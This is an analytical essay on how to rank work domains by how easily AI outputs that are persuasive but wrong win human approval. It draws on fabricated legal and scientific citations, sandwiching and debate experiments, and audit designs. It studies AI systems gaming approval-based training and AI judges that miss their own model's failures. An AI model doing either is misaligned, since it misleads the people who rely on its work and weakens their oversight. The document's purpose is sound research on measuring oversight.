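Almost anyone can look up a legal citation in a minute or two, yet fabricated citations have become the best-known failure of AI in legal work. In the first famous case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York penalised two lawyers in 2023 whose brief relied on decisions that ChatGPT had invented. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for checking citations from the nonprofit Free Law Project.

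Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of such cases. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it contained 2,334 by late November 2026, up from 1,352 in Charlotin's count that spring. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, Hicks reports. These people have the least training, but the check requires hardly any, so they probably didn't know they needed to make it.

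New cases have fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. A little over halfway through the fourth quarter there were 117, which puts the full quarter on pace for about 200. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. He also thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

Scientific papers have the same problem on a larger scale. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to match 111 million references from 2.5 million papers to real publications. They estimate that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. About 79% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv, where researchers post papers before publication, got past its moderators, whose job doesn't include auditing references. When journals published papers from bioRxiv,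 a similar site for biology, 85% of the unmatched references remained.

Having several expert reviewers didn't solve the problem either. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) analysed 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers that the AI conference NeurIPS had accepted in 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. They could presumably have recognised a fake with a quick search, but reviewers read for the argument and take the references on trust.

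Mathematical research is at the other extreme, since checking a new proof can take a specialist days or weeks. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs in some and clarifying statements in others. The mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors.

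So an error that took expertise to recognise was found in a day, while fake citations that anyone could have looked up stayed in published papers. The difference is probably whether anyone looked. A famous company had just announced hundreds of results, and many capable people had reason to read them. Nobody has a similar reason to look up the 43rd reference in an ordinary paper. A ranking based only on how much effort a check takes would miss this difference, so it would also need to include how often people actually check.

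The two cases aren't directly comparable. The one-day delay is for a single error in a highly publicised release, and the errors Townsend expects could take much longer to surface. But the contrast does show that laborious checking and slow detection don't always occur together.

### How detection can reverse a ranking

All of these records include an error only after someone has noticed it, so the recorded error rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of errors that people detect.

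| | Bug fixes | Pension plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True error rate | 5% | 20% |
| Share of errors detected | 80% | 10% |
| Error rate on record | 4% | 2% |

In this invented example, pension plans are wrong four times as often as bug fixes, but bug fixes have twice as many recorded errors. Out of 1,000 bug fixes, 50 are wrong and people find 40 of them. Out of 1,000 pension plans, 200 are wrong and people find 20. The order reverses because people are eight times as likely to detect a wrong bug fix as a wrong pension plan, which outweighs the fourfold difference in true error rates. People would have to find more than 20% of the wrong pension plans for the recorded errors to rank the two domains correctly.

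This is detection bias, and it works against the simple forecast in particular because the properties that should make gaming easy in a domain, such as slow outcomes and scarce expertise, also keep it from being recorded.

The legal cases show this bias. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on fabricated material. Its coverage of the United States is especially strong because court information is easier to obtain there, so ranking countries by number of cases would partly rank them by access to court records. Inclusion rules also differ between trackers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), reached 100 cases in October 2026, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

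Court filings are also the legal work that opponents examine most closely, because they gain by finding a mistake. An in-house lawyer's memo to a manager has no such reader. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which AI legal research systems hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Lawyers must have caught many of those errors before filing, and others probably went unnoticed. We can't tell from the number of court cases how many were caught and how many were missed.

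A fall in the count is also ambiguous. Hicks describes mistakes ranging from fake cases to arguments that quietly hurt the client. If better tools eliminate the fake cases but the weak arguments remain, the database's count will fall much faster than the number of bad filings. Recorded errors can also rise just because people look harder. If detection of pension errors rose from 10% to 30%, the recorded rate would triple from 2% to 6% with no change in the advice.

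Delay also distorts the dates when gaming appears to begin. Suppose gaming began in pension advice in 2026 and in bug fixing in 2028, and took ten years to surface in pension advice but only a month in bug fixing. The first known case in bug fixing would come about eight years before the first in pension advice, so a historian working in 2030 would wrongly conclude that the simple forecast had failed.

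Automated detection can also report errors that don't exist. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined an earlier estimate of fabricated references in surveys of AI research and traced the apparent evidence to faults in the detection software, which had run titles together and mistaken fragments of tables for references. False flags matter most when real fabrications are rare. If one reference in 300 is fake and a program catches every fake but wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, about three quarters of its flags are false. Zhao and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring how many references failed to match before language models were widely used, and counting only the excess over that baseline.

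Their figures for August 2025 show how much depends on whether one counts errors or calculates a rate.

| Collection | Share of references fabricated | Fabricated references that month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SSRN (social science, law and humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| arXiv (mathematics, physics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| PubMed Central (peer-reviewed journal articles) | 0.27% | 8,140 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |

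PubMed Central has by far the most fabricated references, but only because it contains so many papers. SSRN has the highest rate, by a factor of about five. The differences in rate may reflect how much researchers use AI rather than how easily outcomes in their field can be checked. Zhao and colleagues found higher rates where researchers used AI more for writing, and looking up a reference is equally easy in every field.

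### What remains of the simple forecast

Incident counts can't test the forecast if both many and few incidents count as support for it. If weak checks hide gaming, a defender can correctly say that this detection bias should produce many recorded incidents in programming and almost none in pension advice, as the forecast implies. But the defender then has to name some other observation that would count against the forecast. The obvious candidate is the false approval rate in a random sample of outputs, including those nobody complained about.

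The defender could also say that programming was in the wrong place on the list, because passing a test suite is a low standard. The agent that METR tested sometimes passed maintainers' tests, but none of the changes METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge. If the standard is "ready to merge", programming takes much more work to check than it seems to. This correction seems fair, but it means that a ranking has to specify both the check that training uses and the best check available.

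The forecast is most defensible when limited to the claim that domains with weaker checks show more gaming under equal training pressure. Mahmoud and colleagues' results fit this claim, since the cheap judge led to far more undeserved credit than the better one in both domains. Some controlled experiments fit it too, including the one in which Kenton and colleagues weakened an AI judge and gaming began sooner. But this version can't be used to predict which domain fails first without an estimate of the training pressure in each. AI developers know roughly how much training they do on medicine or tax questions, but outsiders mostly don't.

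Incident counts are still useful for some purposes. One well-documented case proves that a type of failure happens in a domain. A collection of cases shows what the errors people noticed looked like and sets a minimum for the total number of errors. Within a single domain, a count can also show a trend if the same people keep looking in the same way. But counts can't rank domains without an estimate of what share of errors people detect in each. They also don't separate gaming from honest error, because an invented citation looks the same whether training had rewarded it or the model lacked the information.

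A lack of recorded incidents in a domain is weak evidence that AI isn't failing there. If each error has a 1% chance of being detected, independently of the others, a domain with 50 wrong outputs has about a 61% chance of having no recorded incidents.

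## How could a ranking be built and tested?

A useful ranking would start from properties that someone can score in advance, because recorded incidents depend too much on who is looking to rank domains reliably. To test it, researchers would use random samples of outputs, including those nobody complained about.

### Tasks rather than occupations

A single score for personal financial advisers would misdescribe at least one of their tasks. An adviser calculates how much a client may pay into a pension this year and recommends how to invest the money for the next ten years. A program can check the calculation in seconds, but it may take a decade to show that the recommendation was wrong.

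That score would also depend heavily on how the ranker weights the tasks. In *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) convert O*NET's survey answers about how often workers do each task into that task's share of a job. A daily task counts as 260 occurrences a year, and one reported as done more often than monthly counts as 24. O*NET doesn't record how long tasks take, so they assume every occurrence takes equally long, which they acknowledge may underweight rare, lengthy work.

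Suppose the adviser calculates contribution limits daily and writes 24 full plans a year. The calculations make up 92% of the job by frequency, but if a calculation takes ten minutes and a plan takes ten hours, the plans take up 85% of the time. If a calculation has a difficulty score of 1 and a plan has a score of 10, the occupation would score 1.8 weighted by frequency and 8.6 weighted by time.

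Forecasts of automation have had the same problem. According to a review by Epoch AI, an influential study of whole occupations estimated that about half of American employment was at high risk. Later studies of individual tasks gave much lower figures, including 9% across the OECD countries.

### Three ways to combine the scores

The table gives each of six tasks four invented scores, from 1 (easy to check) to 10 (hard to check). The last three columns show the average, the product and the highest of those scores. Each task's rank is in brackets, with 1 being the hardest to check.

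| Task | Delay | Noise | Expertise | Cost | Average | Product | Worst score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pension plan | 9 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 7.75 (1) | 3,402 (1) | 9 (1=) |
| Choice of rust-proof coating | 9 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 5.75 (2) | 378 (3) | 9 (1=) |
| Sales forecast | 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5.25 (3) | 630 (2) | 7 (4) |
| Bug fix | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4.25 (4) | 300 (4) | 5 (5) |
| Tax calculation | 8 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3.75 (5) | 64 (5) | 8 (3) |
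| Sorting function | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 (6) | 2 (6) | 2 (6) |

The coating and the sales forecast swap places when the scores are multiplied, because the coating has almost no noise and a single low score greatly reduces the result. The tax calculation rises from fifth to third under the worst-score rule, because the authorities might not audit it for years. That seems wrong for a calculation a colleague could redo in twenty minutes.

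The product also depends on where the scale starts. If the same scores ran from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, the coating, the tax calculation and the sorting function would all have a product of zero, and the coating would drop below the bug fix.

A fourth rule fits the earlier reasoning about detection better. People can discover an error from the eventual outcome or from an early check. The outcome is little help if it is very late or very noisy, so its score is the worse of the delay and noise scores. The early check's score is the worse of the expertise and cost scores. Since one working route is enough to expose an error, the task's difficulty is the score of the easier route. The tax calculation scores 8 for its outcome and 4 for an early check, so its difficulty is 4.

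By this rule, the pension plan and the coating tie at 7, followed by the sales forecast at 6, the bug fix at 5, the tax calculation at 4 and the sorting function at 1. Apart from the tie, averaging gives the same order, but only by chance. A task that scored 9 for delay and noise but 1 for expertise and cost would average 5 and rank above the bug fix, even though anyone could check it cheaply.

### Adding capability and pressure

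These scores describe only the check. Gaming also requires wrong outputs for the checker to approve, and training or selection that rewards them. To include both, the next table multiplies the difficulty from the fourth rule by the share of outputs the AI system gets wrong and by optimisation pressure. An optimisation pressure of 0 means no training on the task. These numbers are also invented.

| Task | Difficulty | Share wrong | Pressure | Combined | Change of place |
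| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bug fix | 5 | 30% | 9 | 13.5 | 4th to 1st |
| Pension plan | 7 | 50% | 2 | 7.0 | Joint 1st to 2nd |
| Sales forecast | 6 | 40% | 2 | 4.8 | Stays 3rd |
| Tax calculation | 4 | 10% | 6 | 2.4 | 5th to 4th |
| Choice of rust-proof coating | 7 | 30% | 1 | 2.1 | Joint 1st to 5th |
| Sorting function | 1 | 1% | 10 | 0.1 | Stays 6th |

The bug fix moves to the top because developers train so heavily on code. If a developer trained equally heavily on pension advice, the plan's combined score would rise from 7 to 31.5, more than twice the bug fix's score. A forecast made with these columns therefore needs updating whenever training priorities change.

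Multiplying the three factors makes sense because gaming can't occur if any of them is zero. But it also treats a pressure of 9 as 4.5 times a pressure of 2, which only real counts of graded attempts could justify. The capability column is incomplete too, because a better system makes fewer errors but those errors may be more convincing.

Outsiders would have to estimate pressure from public signs, such as whether an automatic grader exists for the task. As a proxy, the RL Feasibility Index's ratings for simulability and tool access would be safer than the whole index. Two of the index's eight ratings are about verification and feedback, so using all eight would count checkability twice, and in opposite directions.

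### How certain is each place?

Bouquet and Sheffi carry the sampling error in O*NET's surveys through to their final task shares. Someone building a ranking could do something similar by giving each score a plausible range, drawing a value from each range thousands of times, and recalculating the ranking each time.

If each of the four scores behind each average in the first table had an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the pension plan would rank above the coating in about 97% of draws. The coating would rank above the sales forecast in only 68%, so the evidence barely separates those two.

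Independent errors in the four scores partly cancel, but errors that affect all four equally don't. If one AI model's general impression of a task shifted all its scores together, those figures would fall to about 83% and 59%. Ratings also vary between AI models, so the draws should include several models' scores and different combination rules.

The published ranking could give each task a range, such as "second to fourth", or sort tasks into a few broad groups. For an auditor choosing where to spend a thousand hours, a ranking that shows three domains as roughly tied is almost as useful as an exact one.

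### Deciding what to predict

Automation forecasts were often hard to test because they didn't define what would happen or when. Epoch AI notes that most methods rate how automatable tasks are relative to one another, and that only expert surveys give dates. Researchers who rank domains by approval gaming could avoid this problem by publishing the ranking and the outcome they predict before anyone collects the results.

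The most practical outcome to predict is the false approval rate under normal checking. Researchers would have to specify the AI system, the kind of checker, the time they usually spend and the standard for correctness. The checking should be normal because checkers who know that researchers are watching may work harder than usual.

A high rate shows that a domain is open to gaming, but the errors could still be honest mistakes. To detect gaming itself, the researchers would also take the questions that the system gets wrong both before and after training and measure how much the rate rises on them, as Wen and colleagues did. The two measures might produce different rankings. In the rubric experiments, science received more undeserved credit than medicine, but undeserved credit rose more in medicine.

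The alternative is to predict the crossover, the first date when persuasive wrong outputs earn more than correct ones. This is closer to the question but harder to measure, because it takes repeated audits and an estimate of the extra effort a correct output requires. Probably only the developer could supply that estimate. Some domains won't have crossed over by the end of the study, so the analysis would have to treat them as right-censored.

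### Audits, planted errors and old questions

The most direct test is to have experts audit a random sample in depth. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes such an audit for AI-assisted social science. Three economists or quantitative social scientists with doctorates judged all 280 runs without knowing which version of the system had produced them. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.67, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

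The study counted a failure when the final approved or advanced output had at least one critical defect. In the version with human oversight, it counted a success when the human in charge refused to approve a run because of a design flaw. Dividing the failures by the failures plus these refusals would approximate a false approval rate. The number of failures alone is not enough, because a system that produces few flawed outputs can have few failures even if its checker approves all of them.

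An audit's accuracy depends on the experts' judgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that breaking a hard research question into parts can leave some parts on which experts still disagree, such as how much one experiment reveals about a different system. In such domains, it would be more honest to report both the share of outputs that most auditors call wrong and the share that all of them call wrong.

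AI auditors would cut the cost, but they may favour their own model. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on office work, compared each AI judge with other judges on the same runs. By that measure, the share of failures each judge caught was 24 to 33 percentage points lower for its own model than for other models.

Testers who plant errors don't have to find out which outputs are wrong. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into 10 psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A test that planted only false statements would make these reviewers look better than they are.

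The size of the errors matters at least as much. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of graded severity in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. Almost every system caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones, though the weakest missed nearly all of both. The stronger systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors.

To compare domains, researchers would have to plant equally severe errors in each, but it isn't obvious how to compare the severity of an error in a contract with one in a bug fix. One option is to match them by consequence, for example by planting errors that would each cost the client about $1,000. A more basic weakness is that nobody has optimised planted errors to persuade the checker. Using wrong outputs from the trained system itself would solve this, but researchers would have to identify them first.

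A checker can also score well on planted errors by objecting to everything. *To Err Is Human* (2025) guards against this by measuring precision as well as recall when testing an AI tool that looks for mistakes in published papers. It measures recall, the share of mistakes caught, using 90 mistakes planted in 15 papers. It measures precision, the share of objections that are right, by having people review 316 objections to 60 other papers. If the checker approves whatever it doesn't flag, the false approval rate is one minus the recall.

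Only the design that uses old questions includes real outcomes. An AI system could write investment forecasts from 2016 data, advisers could approve or reject them, and researchers could then compare the forecasts and the advisers' decisions with what happened. The system must not have seen the outcomes in training, as in tests of prediction on old records. The advisers must not know the outcomes either, which is harder to ensure because anyone who worked in finance in 2020 remembers the crash. Using anonymised client records or obscure local markets would help. Because outcomes are noisy, researchers would need to compare large groups of forecasts rather than call each unsuccessful one wrong.

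### Sandwiching

Researchers who study AI oversight already have a way to compare non-expert checking with expert judgement. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed choosing tasks where a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts, so that it is "sandwiched" between the two groups. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts then judge the result. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) measures the effect of an oversight method by the gap between what non-experts and experts achieve when they supervise the model.

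Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of this kind of experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that often made mistakes. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. Others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words and had to be answered within five minutes.

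| | Exam questions | Timed reading questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts or untimed readers, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

The combination beat people alone and the model alone, but the experiment was small and departed from the proposal in several ways. Stored answers replaced experts, and participants saw the right answer after each question. The researchers also left out two of the ten participants, whose scores working alone were no longer below the model's. Even when the group's combined vote was most confident, 19% of its exam answers and 12% of its reading answers were wrong.

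*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result on questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. With the model's help, 192 participants answered 71% of the questions correctly, while the model alone answered 75% correctly. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the earlier exam data and found that people did worse if they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. They suggest that people in the earlier experiment may have done well by answering what they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question they can.

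Overall accuracy hides the figure that a ranking needs, but the published numbers allow a rough estimate. Each participant saw exactly one question that the model had initially got wrong, which makes 192 cases, and participants gave the right answer in 72 of them. In the other 120, or about 62%, they accepted the wrong answer or stayed undecided. They gave the right answer in about 82% of the cases where the model was right. The gap between those approval rates is only 20 percentage points. In the earlier toy model, gaming could pay against such checkers once the extra effort of being correct exceeded about a fifth of the reward. (In 20 of the 72 successes, the model had itself switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation, so the checkers deserve even less credit than this suggests.)

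Showing people arguments for both answers helped them when the model was wrong but did not improve their overall accuracy. In a second study, online research made people more confident in the system's answers even when those answers were wrong.

Debate between two AI systems has done somewhat better. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology, and arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken general belief. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while talking to a single AI adviser made no significant difference. Confidence-weighted voting among several judges raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Guessing would score 50%, so even these judges would accept many wrong answers. Debate helped AI judges in some settings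 and may have hurt them in others.

To test a ranking, sandwiching experiments would have to report false approvals separately and run the same design in many domains. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* comes closest to the second requirement, with 1,886 questions from nine sources and more than 420 participants. People's majority answer was right on 69% of fact-searching questions, compared with 87% for the model. On one test of spotting deception, the figures were 83% and 82%. The best form of help also varied. On questions where the model had low confidence, splitting the question into parts raised people's accuracy by 25 points for long reading passages but did not raise it on any of the three deception tests. A domain's place in a ranking could therefore depend on which tools its checkers use.

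### How many domains, and at what price?

The usual way to compare a predicted order with a measured one is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of domains, and d is the difference between a domain's predicted and measured places. A perfect prediction gives ρ = 1, and a completely reversed one gives −1. With ten domains, ρ has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so the typical (root-mean-square) error can't exceed about 2.4 places.

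A true correlation of 0.5 would still be useful for choosing which domains to audit, but a test with ten domains would detect it less than a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 30 domains.

Auditing 300 outputs in each of ten domains at $86 each, the average price of an expert review in GDPval, would cost $258,000. This is a low estimate because those reviewers only had to rank pieces of work, whereas an auditor has to find hidden errors. Using three auditors per output, or covering 30 domains instead of ten, would triple the cost to $774,000. The study would also have to pay the ordinary checkers whose approvals it tests.

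Capable AI systems make the test more expensive, since only wrong outputs count towards the false approval rate. If 30% of outputs are wrong, 300 audits find 90 errors. A measured false approval rate of 40% then has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the audit couldn't reliably distinguish it from 50%. If only 5% are wrong, the same 300 audits find only 15 errors, and the margin grows to about 25 points. Finding 90 errors would then take 1,800 audits per domain, or about $1.5 million for ten domains.

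### Baselines, and the record of automation forecasts

Something simpler than the four properties might explain even a significant correlation. The ranking should predict approval gaming better than AI capability alone, since systems may make more persuasive errors in domains where they are generally better. It should also predict better than AI usage, training pressure or feedback delay alone, and better than asking people in each field how hard their work is to check. If one of these predicts gaming as well as the ranking does, there is little reason to collect the other data.

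A ranking can also be tested on a model that has not yet been trained on approval. If it predicts false approval rates as well for that model as for a trained one, it may be predicting which errors are naturally hard to spot. To count as a forecast of gaming, it would have to predict the rise in those rates after training. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes a similar comparison over time, reporting that the jobs most exposed to AI were already getting worse before the release of ChatGPT, which many people blame for the decline.

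The best-known ranking of occupations shows what can go wrong. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation over the next decade or two. According to Epoch AI, the pair had AI researchers judge whether 70 occupations could be fully automated, then used nine O*NET variables to extend those judgements to the rest.

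The risk scores ranked insurance underwriters among the occupations at highest risk and recreational therapists as the safest, but IndustryWeek reports that between 2013 and 2021, employment of underwriters grew by 16.4% and employment of recreational therapists fell by 8.9%. Across occupations, the correlation between higher risk scores and job losses was only 0.26, so the scores accounted for about 7% of the variation. The economists Coelli and Borland (2019) called the predictions "anything but accurate" after six years. *AI Hasn't Been So Bad for Jobs* describes a US government study by Michael Handel in which 11 occupations that seemed to be at risk from AI grew by an average of 13.9% between 2008 and 2018. Jobs for interpreters and translators grew by 49.4%.

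Job growth isn't a fair test of whether a machine could do the work, because employers may not adopt the machine, or demand may grow faster than automation. But the underwriter example shows why a forecast needs to specify its outcome. False approval rates should be easier to predict than employment, since fewer steps separate them from the properties in the ranking.

Newer scores built for AI have had mixed results. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, tested several against American unemployment records from 2010 to 2020. No single score predicted unemployment or job separations, but a combination did. This is some reason to combine measures when ranking domains by approval gaming, although a combination with many adjustable weights can fit ten domains by chance. Researchers would have to set the weights using some domains and test them on others.

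Epoch AI's review describes some automation scores that failed to beat a baseline. The scores correlated with increases in workers' reports of how automated their jobs were, but they added nothing to the prediction once researchers controlled for ordinary job characteristics, such as whether the speed of equipment set the pace of work. The review also found that scores designed for AI were only weakly correlated with one another, with the closest pair sharing only 8% of their variation. Two teams ranking domains for approval gaming could easily disagree as much, which is another reason to test several rankings on the same audits.

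### What existing worker evaluations could add

A large set of approvals already exists. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced American workers judged AI answers to realistic examples of O*NET tasks without being told that AI had written them. Mertens and colleagues reported more than 17,000 evaluations in March and had 60,845 by July, covering 6,648 tasks and 41 models.

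Workers rated each answer from 1 to 9, and a score of at least 7 meant a manager would accept it without edits. Overall, 60% of answers scored at least 7, ranging from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study included only tasks that a written answer could complete. This is the widest available comparison of approval across kinds of work, but it doesn't measure correctness, so legal work could rank last because AI is worse at it or because legal workers are harder to fool.

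An audit could tell these apart. Researchers could draw a random sample of accepted and rejected answers from each job family and have experts check them in depth without seeing the original ratings. The false approval rate would be the share of wrong answers that workers had accepted. The first round of checking is already done. The sample should include many workers, because one person rated all five answers to each example and may have missed the same kind of error in several of them.

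Comparing older and newer models is useful too. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, acceptance of the leading models' answers rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If an audit found that correctness had risen by only 4 points, the other 6 or so would have to come from workers accepting more wrong answers or rejecting fewer right ones. Repeating the calculation for each job family would show where acceptance had risen most relative to correctness, though not whether training for approval had caused the difference.

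The answers were at most 700 words long, and each task came with all the information needed to complete it. These limits exclude much of the work in which errors stay hidden longest, such as a plan that depends on years of a client's records. An audit of these evaluations could test the lower and middle parts of a ranking with fairly little effort, but testing the top would need new data.
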